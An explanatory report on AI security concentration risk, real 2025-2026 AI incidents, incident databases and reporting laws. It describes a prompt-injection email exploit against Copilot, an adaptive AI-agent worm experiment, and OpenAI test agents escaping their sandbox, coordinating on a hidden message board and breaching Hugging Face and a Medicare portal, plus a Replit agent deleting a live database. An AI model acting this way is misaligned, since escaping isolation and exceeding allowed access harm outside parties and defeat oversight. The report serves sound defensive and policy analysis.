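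A survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI in the lead instead, with about 56% of spending. The technology chiefs surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, which adds up to 89% for the same three companies. Vendor data in Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) puts their combined share at 76%, down from 90% a year earlier.

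The surveys therefore support a figure of around 80% or more for business spending in 2025, but not for the number of systems in use. Trout and colleagues later say that nobody systematically tracks the percentage of agents that rely on the same three providers. The best direct evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents. Almost all the agents it covers rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that UK financial authorities already treat this kind of concentration as a possible risk to the whole financial system.

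A provider's market share overstates how far a single flaw would reach, because each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways. But models from different providers can also share flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share vulnerabilities. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that training different models on the outputs of the same model made their weaknesses overlap more.

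Programs written by different models can also share faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models between them, write 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents in financial markets. Misleading information produced errors five to seven times as large as random noise alone did, because the agents made the same mistakes at the same time. The study concludes that using more models from more providers would not remove the main cause. Its markets were simpler than real ones, where other forces could strengthen or weaken the effect.

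### The case for sharing one system

A shared system may also be much better defended. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators. He adds that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato that protect South American farmers from crop disease.

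If expert defence cuts the yearly chance of disaster for the thousand firms' shared system from 1% to 0.1%, the average loss drops from $10 million to $1 million a year, clearly better than with separate systems. But the standard deviation is still about $32 million, ten times that of separate systems, and the firms face a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion. Whether they should accept this depends on whether they, or their insurers, could survive a $1 billion loss.

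Repairs are also easier. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it once for every customer, and Trout and colleagues report that providers have rapidly patched flaws that researchers found. They add that AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, which gives old flaws less time to do harm but can also introduce new ones. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. This should work well in an outage, but developers have no reason to switch if they don't know that a flaw is leaking data.

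*The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that concentration may simplify evaluation, since evaluators can focus on a handful of models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, similarly argue that if every employer ranks candidates with the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate, because the results depend directly on one ranking. They also point out that a shared algorithm can change who gets the jobs, but not how many jobs there are. That limit doesn't apply to security, where a shared flaw can harm every user without a matching gain for anyone else.

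Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that common fears about uniform software are oversimplified. They recommend combining uniform software with automated diversity, which automatically varies the internal details of each copy so that an attack on one may fail on another. How to do this for a language model's learned behaviour is less obvious, since copies of a model normally have the same weights.

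### A worm that adapts to each machine

Diversity works best against attacks that depend on a particular flaw. Computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have traditionally relied on such flaws. In 2017 the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days, including computers in the UK's National Health Service. Its method of attack was fixed, so patching the flaw was enough to stop it. The patch had been available for months, but many organisations had not installed it.

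In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report building a worm that uses an AI agent to examine each machine it reaches and devise an attack to suit that machine's weaknesses, so the worm does not depend on one flaw. The agent runs on an open-weight language model small enough for a single GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it runs the model there and uses it to direct copies on less powerful machines. The worm does not need an account with an AI company, so no company can cut off its access to the model.

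The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. The researchers had given every machine common, known vulnerabilities. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

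The test network favoured the worm because it had no internal barriers. In an online FAQ, Guan and colleagues call it a worst case and say that even basic barriers would substantially limit the worm's reach. The worm did not look for previously unknown flaws, so the experiment is evidence of how harm spreads, not of how many undetected flaws exist. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because attacking each machine required hundreds of calls to the language model. Faster hardware would shorten that time. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, never ran it outside the isolated network and have not published the code.

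*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence for a worm's ability to adapt by itself than for its ability to operate in secret. Once widespread, such a worm might keep running after defenders removed the machine that launched it, because its copies can supply their own computing power. Defenders could still stop it from spreading by dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching known flaws.

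## What have real AI security failures shown?

The worm ran only on a test network, but five cases from 2025 and 2026 involved products and networks that people were using. In one, researchers reported the flaw and nobody has documented any harm to a customer. The other four caused damage ranging from unauthorised access to government files to the theft of about $6.3 billion.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw

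The AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their company's emails and documents. Some of those emails come from strangers, and language models cannot reliably tell information from instructions. In 2025 the security company Aim Security demonstrated an exploit in which Copilot read a stranger's email and followed the instructions in it. Copilot gathered confidential material from elsewhere in the company's files and sent it where the attacker could read it. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the exploit, describes it as the first of its kind against a language-model product in real use.

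Microsoft began selling Copilot to large companies in November 2023 and disclosed the flaw in June 2025, so it went unnoticed for at most about a year and a half. An employee could have triggered it without clicking on anything, by asking an ordinary question that led Copilot to the email.

The damage would have depended on how much Copilot could read. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attack on a customer. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a victim might have seen no sign of such a theft.

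The flaw came from combining three normal tasks for an assistant: reading email, looking up documents and fetching things from the web. The same analysis describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported the Deep Research flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Two companies had sold products with much the same weakness, so buying from both would have given a customer little protection against it.

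### Instagram accounts and Meta's support chatbot

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. The assistant could start a password reset, but the process did not properly verify the email address, so a stranger could ask for access to someone else's account and get it (Muncaster, 2026, *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*).

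Accounts differ on how long this went on. *Meta AI Support Breach* (Tech Times, 2026) puts it at six weeks. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) calls the abuse "months-long". *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports several months, citing hackers' messages that the news site 404 Media had reviewed. If the flaw arrived with the assistant, it could have lasted about three months at most.

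Finding the trigger took no skill, because it was just a dishonest request. Honest customers probably never noticed the flaw because they were resetting their own accounts, and a reset looked the same to them with or without the check. Meanwhile, hackers were telling each other about the flaw while the defender remained unaware of it.

The chatbot gave away one account per request, but a chatbot can handle thousands of requests without staff noticing a pattern. Tech Times reports that attackers may have compromised 20,225 accounts and that stolen account names were on sale in criminal markets. 404 Media made the abuse public around the start of June, and Meta then fixed the flaw and began notifying victims.

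Whittaker, who had seen Meta's notification letter, writes that the trick worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Tangermann had earlier written that hackers could get past two-factor authentication too. If Whittaker is right, this older, optional safeguard protected everyone who had switched it on, even though the new AI system failed.

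### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software.

OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which did have internet access, so the isolation depended heavily on that one piece of software. Artifactory had flaws unknown to its maker, JFrog, and many of the agents shared one login for it.

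Nobody knew about the flaws, but people at OpenAI had seen signs that agents were misusing the service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in training left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed and became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test but decided they did not need to stop it.

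On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash had not understood that agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

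Tasks that may have been impossible triggered the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents searched for the answers online and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Most agents already had the correct answer by then, but they had read that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so continuing the attack could not have improved their scores.

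The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet. They combined these with previously unknown flaws in the company's own software and ran commands on 41 of its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The message board sped this up, since any agent could use what another had discovered. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also changed code in one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live products.

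Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack by 16 July, when it announced the breach without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its part in the breach only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents inside its network. It then shut down the test, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

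Much of this comes from OpenAI's account of its own failure. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It adds that the test ran without the safeguards in its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. But customers probably give OpenAI's agents far more than a hundred times as many tasks as its testers do, which could cancel out the lower risk per task.

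### The Australian Medicare portal

Three weeks before the July attack began, an OpenAI agent broke into another organisation's system, a statistics portal where the Australian government publishes figures about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal had a flaw that let visitors run instructions on its server without an account or password.

On 18 June an agent exploited this flaw during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Its assignment sounds harmless, unlike those of the agents in the Hugging Face case. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it opened both public and non-public files. The agent reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports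 and OpenAI's statement. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, describes the three besides the Medicare portal as potentially compromised. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the direct effects minor.

Nobody stopped the agent because nobody noticed it at the time. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face breach led it to review old records. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. After reading the email, the agency took four days to alert Australia's cyber security authorities and another week to ask OpenAI for details. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and texts, also describes delays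 inside the government.

The Medicare and Hugging Face cases are not independent evidence. OpenAI's agents caused both within a month of each other, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because it was investigating the Hugging Face breach.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies it.

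The thieves used employees' computers, stolen credentials, an internal AI tool and an overly broad permission, and do not seem to have needed a rare flaw. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the thieves had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the thieves had already learned who worked with whom. In September they posed as recruiters and got another engineer to download a coding test containing malicious software. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and the AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets.

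Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to make the wallet system approve their withdrawals. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and moved on to others. The withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The losses averaged about $26 million a minute, more than twice Knight Capital's rate of loss in 2012.

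Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had suspended deposits and withdrawals and cancelled the attackers' access, and that it would cover all losses. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion missing. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company has rebuilt its systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

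Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, presents AI as central to the hack. "Vibe coding" means writing software by telling an AI tool what it should do. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, also considers the AI tool the real novelty, because it belonged to the victim. But in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says of all the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the overly broad permission, that "None of it required a model".

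The conventional preparation probably explains more of the loss than the AI tool does. The attackers had already got into two engineers' computers without the tool, so they might well have reached two more in the same way. But the attack might still have failed without the tool, because Binance had caught one infection and each further attempt to trick an employee risked discovery. An AI tool that can reach many employees' systems is valuable to anyone who takes over one employee's computer.

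### Two older software failures

Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike outage each began with a hidden flaw in software that many organisations used, though neither was an AI failure.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record specially written text. The flaw dated from 2013, and a researcher at Alibaba's cloud division reported it in November 2021. By then a huge number of products contained Log4j, and many of their owners did not know it. The flaw became public that December, and within days attackers were using it on a large scale. But the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that there had been fewer successful attacks than many experts had predicted. The enormous repair effort may be part of the reason.

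The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update, which triggered a programming mistake that had been in the software since February. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand. Parametrix, a company that analyses such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

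### How the cases compare

| Case | Unknown technical flaw | Excessive permissions or weak isolation | Time unnoticed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Yes | Yes: outsiders' emails could steer a tool with access to private files | At most about 18 months | None documented |
| Instagram | Yes, a missing check | Yes: the chatbot could start password resets | Six weeks to about three months | 20,225 accounts potentially compromised |
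| Hugging Face | Yes, several | Yes: shared login and a route to the internet | Several weeks, despite warnings | 41 servers breached, private code and data copied |
| Medicare | Yes, in the portal | Yes: the agent could attack outside systems | About two months | Non-public files opened |
| Binance | None reported | Yes: over-broad permission | Up to five months, with one infection caught | $6.3 billion stolen, $2.85 billion of it frozen or intercepted |
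| Log4Shell | Yes | Not the main cause | Eight years | Widespread attacks, fewer than many experts feared |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes: one update could crash the whole computer | Five months | About $5.4 billion for large US companies |

None of the five AI cases involved a rare hidden flaw that led to a catastrophe. Four involved unknown flaws but did limited harm, and the fifth caused an enormous loss without depending on such a flaw. The CrowdStrike case comes closest and shows that this sequence can happen in software, though the worst of the damage came from crashes, not an attack.

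Excessive permissions or weak isolation contributed to all five AI cases. In three, the unknown flaw was in ordinary software: Meta's password reset, Artifactory and Hugging Face's servers, and the Medicare portal. Only the Copilot exploit depended on how a language model treats the text it reads. This fits the view that most AI security problems today lie outside the model, but five well-publicised cases are not a random sample, and ordinary break-ins may be easier to recognise than attacks on a model.

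The small losses at Hugging Face also understate the danger. The agents had administrator-level access to a company that supplies models and data to developers around the world, and they used it to look for test answers. A thief or saboteur with the same access could have done far more damage.

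## How are AI incident databases compiled?

The cases above are well known because journalists, investigators and the companies wrote about them. Incident databases gather thousands of such reports so that developers can avoid repeating one another's mistakes. The idea comes from aviation, where US law requires the industry to report accidents and incidents. Specialists investigate them, and the findings go into a database that anyone can search. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives this practice much of the credit for safer air travel, citing an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

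Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in late 2018 as a spreadsheet, and first had to decide what to call its entries. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls choosing "incidents" after rejecting "accidents" and "failures", which leave out intended harm, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards", which are not events. In aviation, an incident is a close call, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out, but in the AI database the word also covers actual harm.

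No law required AI companies to report their failures, so the first records came from the web. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant started with links that two other people had gathered, used them to choose search terms, and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. By May 2026 the collection had grown to 6,173 reports.

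### One event, step by step

Suppose a volunteer submits a news article about the Instagram account thefts to the database. Under the current rules, set out in Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide, the article first enters as a report, with its own title, author, date and full text. A report is a piece of evidence, while an incident is the editors' own short, numbered account of an event and can have many reports attached. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, with between one and 58 reports per incident.

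An editor then checks the article against five questions.

| Question | Instagram case |
|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes, strangers took over accounts in spring 2026 |
| Is there an identifiable AI system? | Yes, Meta's support assistant |
| Did the AI system help cause the event? | Yes, it could start password resets |
| Was there harm or credible near harm? | Yes, people lost control of their accounts |
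| Is the evidence adequate? | Yes, including Meta's letter to victims |

The editors' third question, often the hardest, is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. At Instagram, the missing check was in the password-reset process, not in the language model, but Atherton and McGregor count the surrounding software and permissions as part of the AI system. The Binance theft would be harder to classify, since the thieves might have succeeded without the AI tool. If an AI project leaks employees' data only because of flaws in conventional access controls, the leak is not an AI incident.

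Next, the editor searches for an existing record of the same event, trying company names, system names, places and distinctive phrases. If there is one, the editor adds the article to it as another report, and does the same with later articles about a lawsuit or a regulator's findings. If there isn't, the editor creates a new incident. The guide also defines variants, which are separate events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If Meta's repair had failed and hackers had used the same trick again, that could be a variant.

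All the stolen accounts would probably share one record. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against creating an incident for every target in a campaign, though one victim can get a separate record if that case has its own well-documented date or consequences. A single incident can therefore cover one stolen account or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated and widespread harm as one of the field's open problems.

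Dating the incident is also hard because news reports disagree about when the thefts began. The editor should use the date of the first documented harm. If that is unknown and no lawsuit or investigation gives a date, the editor should use the date of the first public report, here around the start of June. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of an event with no clear beginning or end. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials introduced the faulty parts of the system, and the harm to families who lost their children to foster care has no obvious end date.

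The editor also writes a title in the past tense and a description of about 500 characters. A suitable title might be "Meta's AI Support Assistant Reportedly Gave Strangers Control of Instagram Accounts". It includes "reportedly" because the database records public allegations and does not rule on whether they are true. When a company admits something, the editor can state it directly.

Finally, the editor adds tags for the system's developer, the organisation or person that used it, the people harmed and the systems involved. The editor includes both specific names and general classes, such as "chatbots", so that researchers can find similar events at other companies. If the developer is unknown, editors must not guess from the system's style or popularity.

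### Why an unused flaw is not an incident

The guide's most important rule for rare hidden flaws is that "A vulnerability report without exploitation-related harm is generally an issue." Issues are recorded separately from incidents and cover harm that has yet to happen or that nobody has detected. A flaw counts as an incident when attackers use it, when a real target comes close to harm, or when the AI system's excessive permissions lead to actual unauthorised access. A failed attack can count as a near miss, but a routine attempt that the defences blocked does not.

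*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed the category of "issues" for reports of risks without a harmful event. Such reports had piled up in the database's review queue in the two years since it opened to the public. One of the paper's examples is an article about how slight changes to a street sign can fool an image-recognition system. The article did not qualify as an incident because "the vulnerability has yet to be exploited."

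By the same reasoning, the Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw would normally be classed as an issue because nobody has documented a victim, but the Medicare portal flaw counts as an incident because an agent used it.

It makes sense to list issues separately from incidents, because if every proof of concept counted as an incident, a few productive security researchers could double the count without anyone being harmed. But this rule also leaves unused flaws off the incident list, however dangerous they are, and the issue list can include only flaws that somebody has found and made public. When attackers do use a flaw, the incident record gives the date of the harm, not the date the flaw appeared. An AI flaw with the history of Log4Shell, which dated from 2013, would be listed under 2021.

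The rule has not always been followed. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three of the 12 matching incidents from 2025 were reports of safety tests.

### Other collections

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software for most of what the AI Incident Database's editors do by hand. It draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related groups a day:

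1. A small model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
2. The models label each article separately. If most of the articles in a group have a different label from the group itself, the group's label changes to match.
3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the country and the severity of the harm.
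4. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD records between 10 and 30 AI incidents and hazards a day from news stories (it gives both figures). It does not independently verify the stories.

Human curators compile AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which has a wider scope that includes controversies and automated systems that are not AI. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public collection, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, includes sudden public events that only potentially cause harm.

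MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so an event's appearance in both is not extra evidence that it happened. The tracker uses a language model to classify each incident from the database's reports and rate its severity in ten categories of harm. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still describes any trends as only indicative.

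Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled records on AI agents and other autonomous systems in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, the team looked for shared identifiers, links, quotations and similar titles, and a curator reviewed every possible match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

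Kumar and colleagues link each of their 487 records to a source and quote it word for word. The quotation makes the record easy to check, but proves only that the source made the claim. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review does not measure how often two people working separately would agree. The team's employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

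Unlike the AI Incident Database, the registry lists flaws that have caused harm together with flaws that have not, and labels them differently. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry classifies this as realized harm because a real party suffered a loss. It classifies the Copilot flaw as demonstrated because researchers showed only that the harm was possible.

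| Collection | Main source | What one record covers | Who sorts the material | Where an unused flaw goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted articles, filings and posts | A specific event | Human editors | Separate list of issues |
| OECD monitor | Groups of news articles | An incident or hazard | Language models | Hazards, if it makes the news |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | An incident or controversy | Human curators | Same list, if it causes a public event |
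| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database reports | An existing incident, reclassified | A language model | No list of its own |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | An event, campaign or disclosed flaw | Human curator and reviewer | Same list, labelled as demonstrated |

### Why the totals differ so much

In mid-2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents, more than six times the AI Incident Database's 1,460. The monitor also held 5,312 hazards, a separate category roughly comparable to the AI Incident Database's "issues".

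The gap exists partly because the monitor's software scans the news every day, whereas the AI Incident Database depends on people's submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

The monitor also splits single events into several entries. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become separate events. News about serious incidents often comes out later than that, and lawsuits and investigations can lead to new articles for years. For example, OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach four days after the victim announced it, so articles about who was responsible could easily have become a second entry.

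Many of the other stories that pass the monitor's filters describe potential vulnerabilities or general patterns, such as how chatbots tend to respond to suicidal users, rather than single events. The AI Incident Database has some of these too, and its editors sometimes group related events under one incident number, which lowers its total.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for self-harm incidents in the United States in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database is smaller, but its 12 matches included six individual cases. The two searches used different filters and covered only one kind of harm, so they don't justify reducing the monitor's total of 9,218 by the same proportion, but that total isn't a count of the times AI has harmed someone either. Mengesha and colleagues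 suggest that even a database with some double counting is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

### Catalogues of weaknesses

Security specialists record software flaws whether or not they have harmed anyone. The best known of these records is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. It had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote about it in 2020. A flaw's number lets software makers, security companies and customers know they are discussing the same flaw, and other organisations use it to attach severity scores and further analysis. McGregor used CVE as a second model for the AI Incident Database, which numbers its incidents for the same reason.

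CVE works best for a defect in a particular piece of software, whereas the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also covers learned behaviour. AVID's *Database* has two types of entry. A report describes one occurrence, with evidence, and a vulnerability describes a recurring type of failure. According to AVID, its 2026 update added 277 reports. Some came from CVE entries and others from automated tools that attack language models to find weaknesses. AVID can therefore include a model's failure in such a test, which the AI Incident Database would not normally count as an incident.

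MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques and ways to counter them (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). One technique may work against hundreds of products, and one product may be open to dozens of techniques, so the number of entries in ATLAS is a poor measure of how many flaws exist. According to AVID, ATLAS covers deliberate attacks, while AVID also includes unintentional failures.

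These catalogues cover some of what incident databases miss, but they work less well for AI than for ordinary software. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) say in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* that the field still needs clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into existing systems for managing flaws.

### The shared network that never appeared

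The plan was for companies and governments to keep their own incident databases and share the contents, since McGregor did not expect one small organisation to record everything. By 2022, McGregor, Paeth and Lam were designing a common identifier to link these databases. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

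Companies know more than anyone else about their own failures, but McGregor argues that the law discourages them from recording what they know, because an opposing lawyer could use an honest internal account of how a product hurt someone. This risk became more obvious in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

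This is the founder's explanation, and fear of bad publicity might explain the silence equally well. In 2023 the database's editors began marking public responses from the companies behind each incident, hoping to learn technical details. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had such a response. They conclude that the database falls short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, because news stories rarely explain what went wrong inside a system and AI has no equivalent of aviation's crash investigators. OpenAI's detailed report on the Hugging Face breach is an exception, but OpenAI published it after the victim had already made the breach public.

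Governments could collect the information instead, as they do for plane crashes and the side effects of drugs. McGregor thinks they should start with AI security incidents. Companies and governments have shared data about software flaws for decades, which is widely seen as good for both, whereas a public record of harmful products helps people sue the companies that made them. MITRE already runs a limited scheme through which organisations share anonymised data about AI incidents. It builds on two years of similar work among ATLAS users.

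## Who must report AI incidents, and what do the rules miss?

California and the European Union already require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. But these laws have high thresholds, and the public sees little of what developers report.

### California's threshold

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Fines can reach $1 million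 per violation (CalMatters, 2025).

A critical safety incident is any of these:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

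"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Under this definition, if a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody got hurt. The developer also would not have to report a dangerous flaw that nobody had exploited.

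The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, also fell short of the reporting threshold. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The item about deception comes closest to applying, since the agents got around OpenAI's isolation, but that item also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

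Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have required reports of events that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had occurred. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

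Little of what California receives will become public, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary that combines incidents and removes names. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first summary may cover almost no incidents.

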